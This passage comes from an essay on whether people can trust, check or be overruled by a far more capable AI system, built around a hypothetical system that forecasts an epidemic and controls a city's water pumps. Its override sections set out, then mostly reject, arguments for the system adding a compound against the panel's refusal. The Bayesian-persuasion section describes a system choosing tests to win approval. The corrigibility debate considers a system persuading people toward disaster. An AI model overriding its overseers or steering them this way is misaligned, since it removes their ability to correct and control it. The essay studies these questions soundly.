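The average number of attempts follows from imagining the N_R − 1 concepts shuffled into a line. The shared concepts divide the unshared ones into N_K + 1 stretches, some of which may be empty. By symmetry, each stretch has the same average length, (N_R − 1 − N_K)/(N_K + 1). The explainer works through the first stretch and then needs one more attempt to reach a shared concept. Adding that attempt gives an expected total of

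N_R/(N_K + 1).

Suppose the listener shares 99 concepts with the explainer. An explainer who knows 1,000 concepts needs 10 attempts on average, while one who knows 100,000 needs 1,000, even though the listener knows just as much in both cases. The listener would have to share 9,999 concepts for the second explainer to need only 10 attempts.

The explainer may also be right to give up. In the model, both sides benefit if the explanation succeeds, each attempt takes effort, and neither knows how much they have in common. A failed attempt suggests that the overlap is small. If they initially treat every possible overlap as equally likely, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from a half to about a third after one failure. They should stop when the expected benefit of another attempt no longer justifies the effort, even though they may share a concept they haven't tried. People who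 start confident about the size of the overlap will persist longer, because a few failures hardly change their estimate and rule out some wrong concepts.

Several of the model's assumptions make explanation easier than it usually is. The explainer is honest and communicates perfectly, and both sides want the explanation to succeed. The listener knows how many concepts the explainer has and will accept any chain of links, however long. For the calculation above, Truong and colleagues also assume that every concept links directly to every other. They point out that real knowledge has far fewer links, which would make the search harder.

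But it is unrealistic to assume that the explainer tries concepts at random. A good teacher doesn't, and an AI system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing can guess fairly well what a panel of doctors knows. The formula gives the second explainer a hundred times as much work only because it counts every extra concept as one the explainer might have to try. If the system can tell which concepts the panel shares, knowing more need not slow it down much.

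The assumption about long chains matters more for the panel, because its members already share many starting points with the system, including the disease, the dose and the city. Those starting points aren't enough if the reasoning from them to the forecast takes a million steps. The model therefore shows how explanation can fail for lack of time between parties who could in principle understand each other. It doesn't cover reasoning that the listener could not understand even with unlimited time.

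Truong and colleagues conclude that people may always need to trust complex AI systems to some extent. They regard trust as an inferior substitute for explanation, since a person who accepts a claim on trust can't adapt it to a new case or teach it properly to someone else. They also worry that a language model could win trust with fluent but spurious explanations, and that people would then ask for fewer of them. They suggest that AI systems should earn trust through verifiable track records in particular fields, as calculators have.

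### How a novice can judge an expert

People already take a great deal on trust. *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, opens with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) recounts that Hardwig could imagine gathering the evidence for some of these beliefs himself, but that the world is too large, and his time and intellect too limited, for him to get very far.

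Goldman's *Experts* (2001) reports Hardwig's view that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind but can still give the layperson knowledge. Goldman objects that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may have other reasons to believe that those reasons are good. For example, someone who hears a stranger state a difficult theorem has more reason to believe it if the stranger is a mathematics professor than if the stranger is a nine-year-old.

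Other philosophers ask for more deference. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes Grundmann's "Preemption View", which holds that someone who learns that an authority believes a claim should stop treating her own reasoning as evidence for or against it. The post criticises this framing of expertise because readers can easily take it to justify a natural hierarchy of intelligence. If the panel accepted Grundmann's view, it would have to drop its doubts about the forecast once it knew that the system was an authority on epidemics. But it would first have to establish that the system was an authority, which is the part of the problem Goldman addresses.

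Goldman imagines a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. He had human experts in mind. A large capability gap between an AI and the novice weakens all five, though not equally.

The arguments themselves lose the most value as evidence. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice cannot tell whether it is true. Sometimes she understands it but can't assess it, which is the panel's position with the forecast. In other cases she doesn't understand it at all, as would happen if a system with a conceptual lead reasoned with concepts that humans cannot form. She can still watch how the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, Goldman thinks she may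 take this as a sign of greater expertise. He warns that quick and smooth answers are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. A system far more capable than its critics could probably rebut them whether or not it was right, so the panel would learn little from seeing it win. The oversight method called debate is meant to avoid this problem by setting two strong systems against each other.

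Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru does, even if he is usually right. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong.

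Suppose the panel thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the disease will come, and the system forecasts the disease 80 percent of the time when it is coming and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. A positive forecast should then raise the panel's estimate to about 63 percent. If a second system is equally accurate and makes its errors independently, its agreement should raise the estimate to about 87 percent. If the second system is a copy of the first, the estimate should stay at 63 percent. Systems from different companies fall somewhere between these cases because they may have learned from much of the same data, and the panel would find it hard to know how independent their errors are.

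Goldman's "meta-experts" are people who assess other experts, for instance by awarding degrees. He notes that credentials ultimately rest on agreement, because examiners pass students who have mastered the facts and methods the examiners consider fundamental. No human examiner could assess an AI system this way on reasoning that no human can follow. Another AI system might be able to, but the panel would then need a reason to trust that system. Humans can still test a system on questions with known answers, but this amounts to building a track record.

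Evidence about interests is more useful to novices. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader can use this fact without knowing any oncology. The panel can likewise find out whether the company that built the system also sells the compound. It would find it harder to tell whether training had given the system a bias unrelated to money. Goldman observes that novices have trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares, and the panel would have the same trouble if most epidemic forecasts came from a few similar systems.

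Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. To use them, she needs to know which of the expert's past answers were right, and she can sometimes find out because a statement that is esoteric at one time can be easy to check later. Most people in 2000 could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. If someone keeps making such predictions correctly, a novice can infer that he has some special way of knowing, even if she has no idea what it is.

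A track record is the only one of the five that could still give the panel strong evidence across a large gap, but only if the system has made enough predictions whose outcomes people could observe and the new case resembles the old ones. Developers must not have retrained the system so heavily that it is in effect a different system from the one that earned the record. The record must also include high-stakes decisions, because the system may behave differently when more depends on its advice.

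Preventive advice is also hard to check afterward. If the panel adds the compound and the disease never appears, the forecast may have been right and the compound effective, or there may never have been a threat. A city that always followed the system's advice could go for decades without an epidemic and learn almost nothing about whether the system was right. To build a useful record, it would need to compare itself with similar places that didn't use the compound.

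*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices are unlikely to settle experts' disputes themselves, but doubts that judging the experts instead, as Goldman proposes, will reliably give novices better-justified beliefs. The panel's case gives some support to that doubt, because Goldman's novice can at least compare two experts, while the panel has one system and may have no similarly capable system to compare it with.

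### Persuading honestly with a chosen test

A persuader can mislead people without telling a lie. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. He must truthfully report everything he finds, but he can choose what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose and why, and she updates her beliefs correctly. Even so, he can make her convict twice as often as she would if she knew all the facts.

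To apply the same numbers to the water supply, suppose the panel thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the disease will come, and will approve the compound if its estimate reaches 50 percent. The system aims to win approval whether or not the disease is coming. It can choose the test, such as sampling the city's sewers, but it must report the result honestly.

Without a test, the panel rejects the compound. With a perfect test, it approves the compound only when the disease is coming, which is 30 percent of the time. The system does best with a test that is always positive when the disease is coming and is also positive in three sevenths of the cases when it isn't. Out of 100 cities, the disease is coming to 30, and all of them test positive. Of the other 70, 30 also test positive. The disease is therefore coming to half of the 60 cities that test positive, which just meets the panel's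 threshold. It approves the compound in all 60, including the 30 where approval is a mistake.

The panel has reasoned correctly. It is 50 percent confident of a threat in 60 cities and certain there is none in the other 40, which averages to the correct 30 percent. But the test does not make its decisions more accurate. If the panel always rejected the compound, it would be right in 70 of the 100 cities. If it relies on the test, it correctly approves in 30 and correctly rejects in 40, which is again 70. The system, however, has gained 60 approvals.

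The panel could protect itself by requiring more certainty. The system's highest possible approval rate is the panel's initial estimate divided by its threshold, in this case 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent. If the panel required 90 percent confidence, the system could win approval in at most a third of cases, and only one approval in ten would be mistaken. However, the panel would also reject some proposals that were more likely than not to be right. The system's advantage comes from choosing the test, so the panel could also remove that advantage by choosing the test itself or having someone with no stake in the answer choose it.

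Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or hide the result after it comes in. Kamenica (2019) notes that their model gives the sender more power to commit than other models of communication do. However, the outcome is the same if the sender publicly chooses how much he will privately learn and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal, so it does not depend on forcing him to disclose everything.

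The 60 percent limit holds only if the panel knows how the test works. A positive result raises the panel's confidence only to 50 percent because the panel knows that the test gives a false positive in three sevenths of the cases without disease. If only the system understands the test, the panel has to guess this rate. It might believe that the test is almost perfect, and the system could then win approval much more than 60 percent of the time by choosing a worse test. Or the panel might suspect that the test is worthless and ignore it, even if it is excellent. A large capability gap prevents people from checking the method, so the limit does not protect them.

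The forum post *Bayesian persuasion*, by an economist, connects the model with worries about persuasive AI. One objection in the discussion there is that in most cases nobody could list the possible states of the world, as the mathematics requires. That is a fair criticism of the exact numbers, but the panel's question has only two answers that matter, and a system could benefit from choosing the evidence without calculating the best choice.

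### Whether true but uncheckable arguments manipulate

Philosophers would disagree about whether the system manipulated the panel with this test, because they disagree about what manipulation is. If manipulation means bypassing someone's reason, the system did not manipulate the panel, because the panel reasoned correctly to its decision. If manipulation means hidden influence, it still did not, because the panel knew how the test worked and why the system had chosen it. But on some accounts, a manipulator is indifferent to truth and offers whatever will change the listener's mind, without caring whether it gives her a good reason. On these accounts the system did manipulate the panel, because it picked the test to win approval and would have picked the same one whatever the truth about the disease.

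Now suppose the system is not indifferent. It believes the forecast, the forecast is right, and it gives the panel a sound argument that no member can follow. The members are impressed and vote for the compound. On the indifference account, this isn't manipulation. It may count as hidden influence if the members don't realise what convinced them, for example if the system chose a reassuring tone because it predicted that this would persuade them. The bypassing account is the hardest to apply. The members couldn't follow the argument, so they can't have judged it on its merits, but they may have reasonably decided to believe the system because of its record.

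An argument that the panel cannot check is evidence for its conclusion only if the system is less likely to produce such an argument for a false conclusion than for a true one. Goldman applies the same condition to a second expert's agreement. If the system could argue just as impressively for either side, and might do so, the panel should keep its estimate at 30 percent. A system's skill at persuasion, which experiments can measure, may therefore make its arguments weaker evidence for people who can't check them.

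A speaker can therefore make an uncheckable argument without manipulating the listener. A doctor who says "I can't explain this to you fully, but here is how often I've been right" is openly asking for trust, and her patient can decide whether to give it. The argument becomes manipulative when the speaker presents a claim the listener can only take on trust as one the listener has verified. If the system gives the panel a simple, vivid story about the forecast, and the members come away feeling that they understand it, the system has exploited their judgement even if every sentence in the story is true. This is manipulation under the working definition, which covers exploiting judgement as well as bypassing it.

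### A corrigible system that persuades everyone

AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. On an online AI alignment forum, one writer argued that a corrigible system could still lead people to disaster with their full approval. He compared it to a charismatic religious leader who sincerely tries to help his followers, listens to their criticism and is open about his intentions. The leader never has to force his followers because they want to do what he suggests, but he may come to think that they should all drink poison, and they may agree.

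The writer's own scenario ends less violently. A corrigible system rescues the world from war, cures diseases and earns everyone's trust. People gradually move into a virtual world, ask for greater and greater happiness, and eventually choose to spend eternity in bliss. The last philosopher on Earth then asks the system to help suffering wild animals. The system replies that the others would have wanted this if they had thought about it first, but would now disapprove of any interruption. People had approved every step, and the system had not foreseen the outcome.

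A critic replied that such a system would not be corrigible. In his view, a system that optimises its behaviour to have some effect on people is the central case that corrigibility is meant to exclude, even if the system classifies its behaviour as helping. He also distinguished a system that chooses the action people would approve of now if they saw it from one that chooses actions that will cause people to approve in future, since only the second has an incentive to turn people into yes-men.

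The first writer withdrew his claim about yes-men but kept the rest of his argument. He thought that a long series of suggestions, each enthusiastically endorsed, could lead to a huge range of outcomes, most of them bad. He saw the dispute as depending on how reliably people correct their mistakes when they think things over. If they do so reliably, a series of approved steps should end somewhere good, but otherwise each step may make them less able to notice that something has gone wrong.

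Another participant doubted that any objective line separates manipulation from education. Suppose a man asks an AI system to help him live longer, and the system converts him to a religion because members of a church support one another. The people overseeing the system might see this as religious education, while the man's earlier self might have seen it as manipulation. This participant would have called the case a failure of corrigibility, but the first writer thought that a corrigible system could do such things while honestly trying to help.

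This disagreement is partly about how to define corrigibility. If the definition rules out manipulation, a system that manipulates everyone isn't corrigible. But that definition doesn't help the overseers recognise manipulation, and the accounts of manipulation don't help them much either. The religious leader believes what he says and doesn't hide what he is doing, so neither the indifference account nor the hidden-influence account applies to him. The danger is that his followers no longer want to stop him, even though they still could at any time.

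The panel would face a milder version of this if it came to rely on the system for years. It could keep its power to refuse while the system's advice gradually changed what its members thought worth refusing. Some participants in the exchange suggested limiting the system's abilities or restricting it to narrow fields. The first writer came to see this as more promising. But he had trouble imagining a system that understood people well enough to be corrigible, and was superhuman at engineering or strategy, without also being superhuman at persuasion.

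## Arguments on whether a system may override a refusal

Suppose the panel has seen every argument and test result the system can offer, honestly presented, and still votes against adding the compound. The system controls the pumps and could add it anyway. The case for an override starts with the accepted idea that one person may sometimes stop another from acting on her choice.

### The unsafe bridge

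John Stuart Mill is best known for opposing interference of this kind. Riley, in *John Stuart Mill*, quotes Mill's rule that society may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". But in *On Liberty* (1859), Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. Mill doesn't count this as a real infringement of liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the river.

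The panel also wants to avoid an epidemic, so if the forecast is right, the panel's refusal is a mistake about how to avoid one. *Paternalism* is interference with people against their will and for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. Weak paternalists interfere only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, while strong paternalists also correct the ends. A weak paternalist would stop a man from jumping out of a window if he believes he will float to the ground, but not if he wants to jump because he values spontaneity. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, similarly asks whether someone is mistaken by her own standards or only by an outsider's. If the panel is mistaken, its mistake is the kind that paternalists find easiest to justify correcting.

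When harm is possible but not certain, however, Mill thinks others may warn the traveller but not hold him back, because only the traveller can judge whether his reasons for crossing are worth the risk. The system has had time to warn the panel and has done so, and its forecast is only a probability, so by Mill's test it may not override the refusal.

A defender of the override could reply that if no human can follow the system's reasoning, the panel has not understood the warning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the example, the traveller speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him about the bridge. Even a *soft* paternalist, who respects every voluntary and informed choice, would hold him back, and the defender could say the same of the panel. But the soft paternalist may hold the traveller only long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge, and must let him go if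 he does. The panel already knows what the system predicts but lacks a reason to believe it. The traveller can also still cross later, whereas residents who have drunk the compound cannot undo it.

The man at the window is a harder case, because he may understand the warning and not believe it. Others may restrain him because everyone except him can see that he will fall. In the water-supply example, only the system can judge whether the panel is mistaken. Some members may also refuse because they think it wrong to medicate a whole city on grounds that nobody can examine, and weak paternalism does not permit correcting that moral judgement.

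Mill makes an exception for children and for people too delirious or agitated to think properly. One might argue that every adult is like a child compared with a far more capable system. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) imagines a benevolent system that places all of humanity under a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot look after her own interests. But competence is a threshold, and a patient does not fall below it because her doctor is more intelligent than she is. Mill objected to laws that limited the number of beer-houses to keep the working classes from temptation, because such laws treated them as children. He thought that nobody who valued freedom could accept this unless every effort to educate the workers for freedom had failed and someone had definitively proved that nothing else would work.

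Some objections to paternalism get weaker as the capability gap grows. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, who defends paternalism even towards people who choose voluntarily, lists among the strongest objections to his view the "best judge" argument that outsiders are too distant from someone's life to know what is good for her. This objection would not apply to a system that understood the epidemic and the panel's priorities better than the panel did. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds in Mill both a utilitarian argument and an appeal to the absolute value of free choice, and thinks the utilitarian argument can support only a presumption against interference. A reliable enough system might overcome that presumption.

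In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg compares a person's authority over her own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. A better-run neighbour has no right to take over a country that governs itself badly, so his objection to overriding a refusal does not depend on who knows best. Feinberg accepts soft paternalism, so others may supply information or point out a flaw in her reasoning, but they must then respect her voluntary choice.

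### Refusing for bad reasons or none

Many legal systems protect something like this sovereignty over a person's own body. In *Re C*, an English case from 1993, a man with paranoid schizophrenia had gangrene in his foot. A surgeon gave him a 15 percent chance of surviving without an amputation, but he refused it. His delusions included having had a great international career in medicine. The judge found that he understood enough about the treatment to decide and barred the hospital from amputating without his written consent, and the man survived with his leg intact.

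A year earlier, in *Re T*, Lord Donaldson had written that a competent adult's right to choose holds whether her reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Yet the court allowed doctors to give a woman blood she had refused. Her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, had influenced her, and hospital staff had falsely reassured her about the alternatives to a transfusion. A refusal can therefore bind doctors even when the reason for it is terrible, but it may fail if someone else controlled the patient's decision or misled her about what she was refusing.

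Refusal seems to need less understanding than consent does. If consent waives a claim against other people, as Manson and O'Neill hold, then someone who refuses waives nothing, and her claim stands as if nobody had asked her. The bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, however, argued that the competence a patient needs should rise with the risk of her choice, so that she might be competent to accept a safe, life-saving operation but not to refuse it. Their standard concerns how well she can reason about the choice and does not require her to follow the science behind her doctor's advice. The panel likewise needs to know what it is turning down and what may happen as a result, and it knows both.

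The panel is deciding about other people's bodies, however, and its vote withholds protection from residents who might want it. But an override would put the compound into thousands of people who had not agreed to it, some of whom would refuse if asked. Their right to refuse treatment counts against the override, even if the panel has no right to refuse on their behalf.

### Rescue and permission in advance

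Rescuers can often treat someone who is unable to consent, but not if that person has already refused. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an Ontario doctor treated an unconscious woman after a car accident. She was carrying a card on which she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. The doctor judged that she would die without a transfusion, so he gave her one, and she recovered. She sued, and the courts held him liable for $20,000, even though he had acted in good faith and probably saved her life.

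Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, offers guide dogs as a more favourable model. If a handler tells her dog to cross while a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. Mirsky wants AI systems to be able to disobey in a similar way, but only after a series of steps. The system starts from a standing aim, such as the handler's safety. It then works out what the handler wants now and how she plans to get it, and checks whether her plan conflicts with these aims. If it does, the system can ask for clarification or suggest another plan, and it overrides the command only if necessary.

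A dog that stays put is withholding its help, which is different from acting against a refusal. In the water-supply example, the equivalent would be a system that declined to pump a chemical it had identified as poison. Some of Mirsky's examples go further, such as a dog that pulls its handler away from an obstacle, or a warehouse robot that breaks through a fence to get explosives away from a fire. Bystanders could recognise the danger in either case. The handler also chose to work with a dog trained to do this, so in a sense she agreed to it in advance.

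A city could give its system permission in advance too, for example to shut off the water whenever a sensor detects a toxin, even if an official objects at the time. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to keep them to their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. The permission is useful only if people can tell when it applies. Engineers can inspect the sensor and test the water, but permission to act "whenever the system is confident" would let the system decide how much authority it had.

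### Knowing better and being in charge

A defender could instead argue that the system has authority over the panel. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz argues that legitimate authorities help people do what they already have reason to do, a view he calls the *service conception*. Himma quotes its central thesis in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*: to show that A should have authority over B, one normally shows that B is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by accepting A's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

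A climber who wants to get off a mountain alive already has reason to avoid slopes that might avalanche, but her guide is better at spotting them. She will do best if she follows his instructions without weighing each one against her own less reliable hunches. For this reason, Raz holds that an authority's directive replaces some of a person's other reasons instead of being added to them.

This may be the best argument for the override, because it does not require anyone to understand the system's reasoning, just as the climber does not need to study the physics of snow. The panel already has a duty to protect residents from disease, and if it would do this more reliably by obeying the system, the system seems to have authority over it. Raz also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself, which a panel might struggle to deny when lives are at stake.

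Darwall (2011) replies in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for authority. Suppose a man's sister is much better with money than he is. He has an excellent reason to take her advice, but he doesn't owe her obedience, and she may not move his savings after he has said no. The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring, without further argument, that someone has authority because she knows the right answer. Estlund also thinks that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and a resident could reasonably suspect that the system has a flaw nobody has found.

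The panel's refusal may have authority that does not depend on its accuracy. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot explain why democratic decisions might give people reasons to comply apart from their results. If the panel's authority came only from its accuracy, the panel would lose that authority as soon as a better forecaster arrived, and so would any legislature that made worse decisions than a machine.

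Raz's thesis is about what the panel should do. Even if he is right, it might show that the panel was wrong to refuse without showing that the system may act alone. Similarly, a landlord may not take overdue rent from a tenant's purse, even if the tenant has no good reason to withhold it.

A system could also gain authority simply because people treat it as having authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a state as having *de facto* authority when its subjects generally obey it because many of them, or enough of its officials, think it has the right to command. A city that had followed the system's advice for twenty years might obey it for the same reason, but the habit would not prove that the system had the right to command.

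### Rule by those who know more

The claim that better outcomes justify rule by experts goes back at least to Plato. The political scientist Robert Dahl called such rule *guardianship* and argued that no identifiable group of people had ever shown the knowledge and virtue it requires. A superintelligent system might have the knowledge. Rost points out that critics would then have to say whether guardianship is wrong in itself or only when the guardians are human.

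Part of Dahl's case does not depend on human limits. He distinguished delegating a decision to an expert from giving up final control over it. Someone who follows a doctor's advice can change doctors, and a city that follows an AI system's advice can stop following it. If the system may override refusals, the city loses that option, however good the advice is. Dahl also argued that public decisions combine technical questions with moral ones. The system may be able to predict how many people will fall ill, but the panel also has to decide how much risk the city may impose on healthy people to protect others.

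Supporters of machine guardianship may answer that the system could be better at moral questions too. Philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold argue that safety seems to require this, because people treat one another badly and a powerful system that merely copied human standards would be dangerous. They conclude that giving machines general intelligence means giving them moral authority as well. This conclusion makes them uneasy, and they ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", where machines limit people's options so skilfully that nobody notices.

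Krook thinks no reward could compensate for the loss of autonomy. He gives the example of American slaveholders who defended slavery by claiming that enslaved people were happy. The example shows that contentment does not excuse domination, but not that every loss of autonomy is beyond compensation. People accept seat-belt laws, and a single override of a single vote would leave most of the city's autonomy intact. Krook's worry about skills applies more directly, because a panel that knows the system will correct its mistakes has little reason to study the next proposal carefully, and after some years it may be worse at judging proposals.

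On Philip Pettit's account of freedom, the wrong begins before the override. He defines freedom as the absence of domination, so a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if he never does. A slave is therefore unfree even if her master is kind. On this view, the system dominates the city once it controls the pumps and nobody can stop it, even in years when it does exactly what the panel asks. If it later adds the compound, it is using a power it should not have had.

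Pettit's view implies a fairly concrete remedy, which is to take away the system's unchecked control. It is less clear whether a capability gap alone amounts to domination. A chess program plays far better than any human but dominates nobody, because it can only suggest moves. Rost argues that an agent whose capabilities radically exceed those of its overseers has the power to interfere by its nature, but this assumes that the agent can turn its knowledge into control. That is plausible for a system broadly better than people at persuasion and computer security, and less so for one that is better only at epidemiology.

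Lazar starts from a less demanding idea of freedom than Pettit's, as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. He does not require that interference be impossible, so reliable safeguards on the pumps might be enough to protect freedom. But he thinks that power exercised through AI systems, even for justified ends, must also follow legitimate procedures and be exercised by those with proper authority, because it threatens equality between citizens and their collective self-government as well as their freedom. An override fails this test too, since the body with authority over the water has decided against it.

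### What would justify trusting the system

Suppose that a system may override a refusal if people have good enough grounds for believing that the system is right. The panel cannot examine the system's reasoning, so those grounds have to be indirect, such as its record of past forecasts. If this evidence is strong, it also gives the panel a good reason to approve the compound without being forced. An override would most often be needed when the evidence is weak, but then nobody can show that it is justified.

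A panel might still refuse unreasonably despite the system's excellent record, but other people can see that the refusal is unreasonable. Residents could use the evidence the panel ignored to elect new members, or a court could use it to review the decision. The system would need to act on its own only if there were no time for either.

Rost doubts that track records will remain reliable across a radical gap. One familiar problem is that people don't know what would have happened without the system. The system may also be able to predict and influence the measures by which people judge it. Better measures may not help, because the system could understand more clearly than any human how well a measure reflects what people care about.

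Someone who cares only about outcomes could answer that high stakes make up for doubt. Suppose the compound would save 1,000 lives if the disease is coming and cost 100 if it isn't. If p is the probability that the disease is coming, adding the compound saves lives on average when

1,000p > 100(1 − p),

that is, when p is above about 9 percent. The panel's own initial estimate was 30 percent. On these figures, refusing is a serious mistake even if the system is often wrong.

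But the system also supplies the figures. If a mistake would actually kill 5,000 people, the probability would have to exceed 83 percent. Ordinary safety trials would reveal only some of the harms. A rule that lets high stakes compensate for doubt is easy to abuse, because a system could justify almost any override by predicting a large enough disaster.

If the system is right that the disease is coming and the compound works, people will die because of the panel's refusal. One could argue that the facts, not the panel's evidence, then determine what the system should do. But a system with a subtle fault may be just as confident as a sound one, and no one outside could tell them apart. A rule that only correct systems may override refusals would not help, because both systems would conclude that it allowed them to act. People can decide only whether to build systems that override refusals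 when confident, and if they did, they would have to accept the results from faulty systems as well as sound ones.

Forbidding overrides would let people die in the city whose system is sound. Anyone who supports the prohibition has to believe that it prevents greater harm elsewhere, or that the panel's right to decide justifies accepting those deaths. The argument from lack of evidence would no longer hold if the system had been accurate on hundreds of comparable forecasts that people could check. Estlund's and Pettit's objections would still apply, and so would *Malette*, in which the patient's refusal counted even though the doctor's medical judgement was sound.

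### Refusals that endanger other people

Most arguments against paternalism apply to decisions that mainly affect the person making them. The panel's refusal affects everyone who might catch the disease, including children who have no vote. Mill's rule allows society to use force to prevent harm to others, so it does not protect the panel as it protects the traveller on the bridge. Courts sometimes override parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child, and the panel's position towards residents is closer to a parent's than to that of a patient refusing treatment for herself.

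In practice, though, the law usually gives this power to people who must answer to others. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine for a man who refused vaccination during a smallpox outbreak. His city's health board had required vaccination under authority from the state legislature. The case supports a public body's power to override individuals for the sake of public health, whereas the system would be overriding the public body. Similarly, doctors who want to treat a child against her parents' wishes ask a judge for permission, and the judge can hear from other doctors who know how to test their claims.

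Mill adds that only the prospect of harm to others can justify interference, but that it doesn't always do so. If the compound is dangerous, the override would itself harm others, because it would injure the residents it was meant to protect, and none of them would have had a say.

The remaining case for an override is strongest when thousands will die within hours, no court or official is available, and people can confirm the danger by ordinary means. A system that closed a valve to stop a visible chemical spill, against a confused operator's orders, would have much of the same justification as Mill's rescuer. The water-supply example has none of these features, since the disease is years away and only the system can detect the danger.

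### Rost's six conditions

Rost asks what would happen if people gave a superintelligent system a formal role in government, limited by a constitution. The system would have authority only in a defined area, such as monitoring treaties. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve it, and they would have to renew its authority periodically. Rost also assumes that the system tries to carry out its mandate. This arrangement is more restrained than a system that overrides refusals, so a system that overrides them is likely to have the same failures.

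Rost tests the arrangement against six conditions and treats each as necessary.

| Condition | What it requires | What goes wrong across a radical gap | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | No human can follow the reasons | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability | The system answers to a body that can impose sanctions | The body cannot judge the answers | Contingent on technical progress |
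| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | No one has shown how to guarantee this | Contingent, but disputed |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | It outperforms anyone who contests them | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | It is better at almost everything, so its role grows | Structural, open to better design |
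| Resilience | Government still works if it fails | Everything depends on one system | Structural, open to better design |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist in any version of the arrangement. Institutional designers already seem to know how to approach two of the four structural failures, those of subsidiarity and resilience. Having several systems check one another would reduce the dependence on a single one, though this would conflict with the idea of a single higher authority. Courts or independent reviewers could police the limits of the system's role. They would face pressure because legislatures may hand over new tasks one at a time, a crisis may prompt the system to exceed its mandate, and the boundaries between areas of policy are seldom sharp. A system in charge of water might take on hospitals and then housing, with a good reason for each expansion.

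Rost does not think better design would be enough to secure legitimacy and non-domination. Theories of legitimacy such as John Rawls's require reasons that citizens can assess, and Pettit's theory requires control that citizens can exercise. Both assume that those who govern and those they govern have comparable cognitive abilities, as they always have in human institutions. Rost concludes that philosophers would need to work out what justification and control could mean when this is no longer true.

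Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together when the gap between a system's capability and human understanding becomes too large for people to judge the system independently. Legitimacy requires people to understand the system's reasons, accountability requires them to evaluate its performance, and non-domination requires them to contest its decisions effectively. In a human institution such as a central bank, one check can compensate for another's weakness. The bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but it still has to answer to a legislature, which can replace its leaders.

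If three independent checks each miss 20 percent of harmful decisions, all three will miss the same decision in 0.8 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If all three depend on the same understanding, and miss a decision whenever that understanding fails, together they will still miss 20 percent. A fourth check of the same kind would not help. The city would gain more from a different kind of check, such as a physical limit on the dose the pumps can deliver, which does not depend on anyone judging the system's reasoning.

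Rost's classification is open to question. Its conditions come from democratic and republican theory, so it is not very surprising that an agent nobody can understand fails them. Rost replies that the same framework gives mixed results for existing institutions and shows which failures better design might fix. That is a fair defence of the framework's usefulness, but someone who judges rule by its results could still reject the conditions. Rost also concedes that if the system's reasoning is opaque but not incomprehensible, the legitimacy failure becomes a technical problem. The result may therefore be less severe for a system like the panel's, whose reasoning people may one day be able to follow.

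### Obedience to a tyrant

Rost's arrangement lets people shut the system down, which works only if the system is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. Few methods seem able to guarantee this in a system that could resist. The system might value accepting correction, but that requires engineers to have already given it the right values. Engineers might instead build constraints that no amount of intelligence could get around, but nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. Rost also leaves open whether a system could come to endorse correction through its own reasoning, because it sees that governing well depends on people's trust.

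Even if engineers succeeded, they would still have to decide whether the system should accept every correction from whoever is in charge. Critics of such *unconditional* corrigibility point out that particular people will operate an AI system, not "humanity", and that those people may have seized control of it. A medieval king needed the support of his lords, and a modern dictator needs soldiers and officials who may refuse his orders. With capable and obedient machines, a ruler might need no one's cooperation. For instance, a mayor who had lost an election could dismiss the panel and order the system to cut off water to the districts that voted against him.

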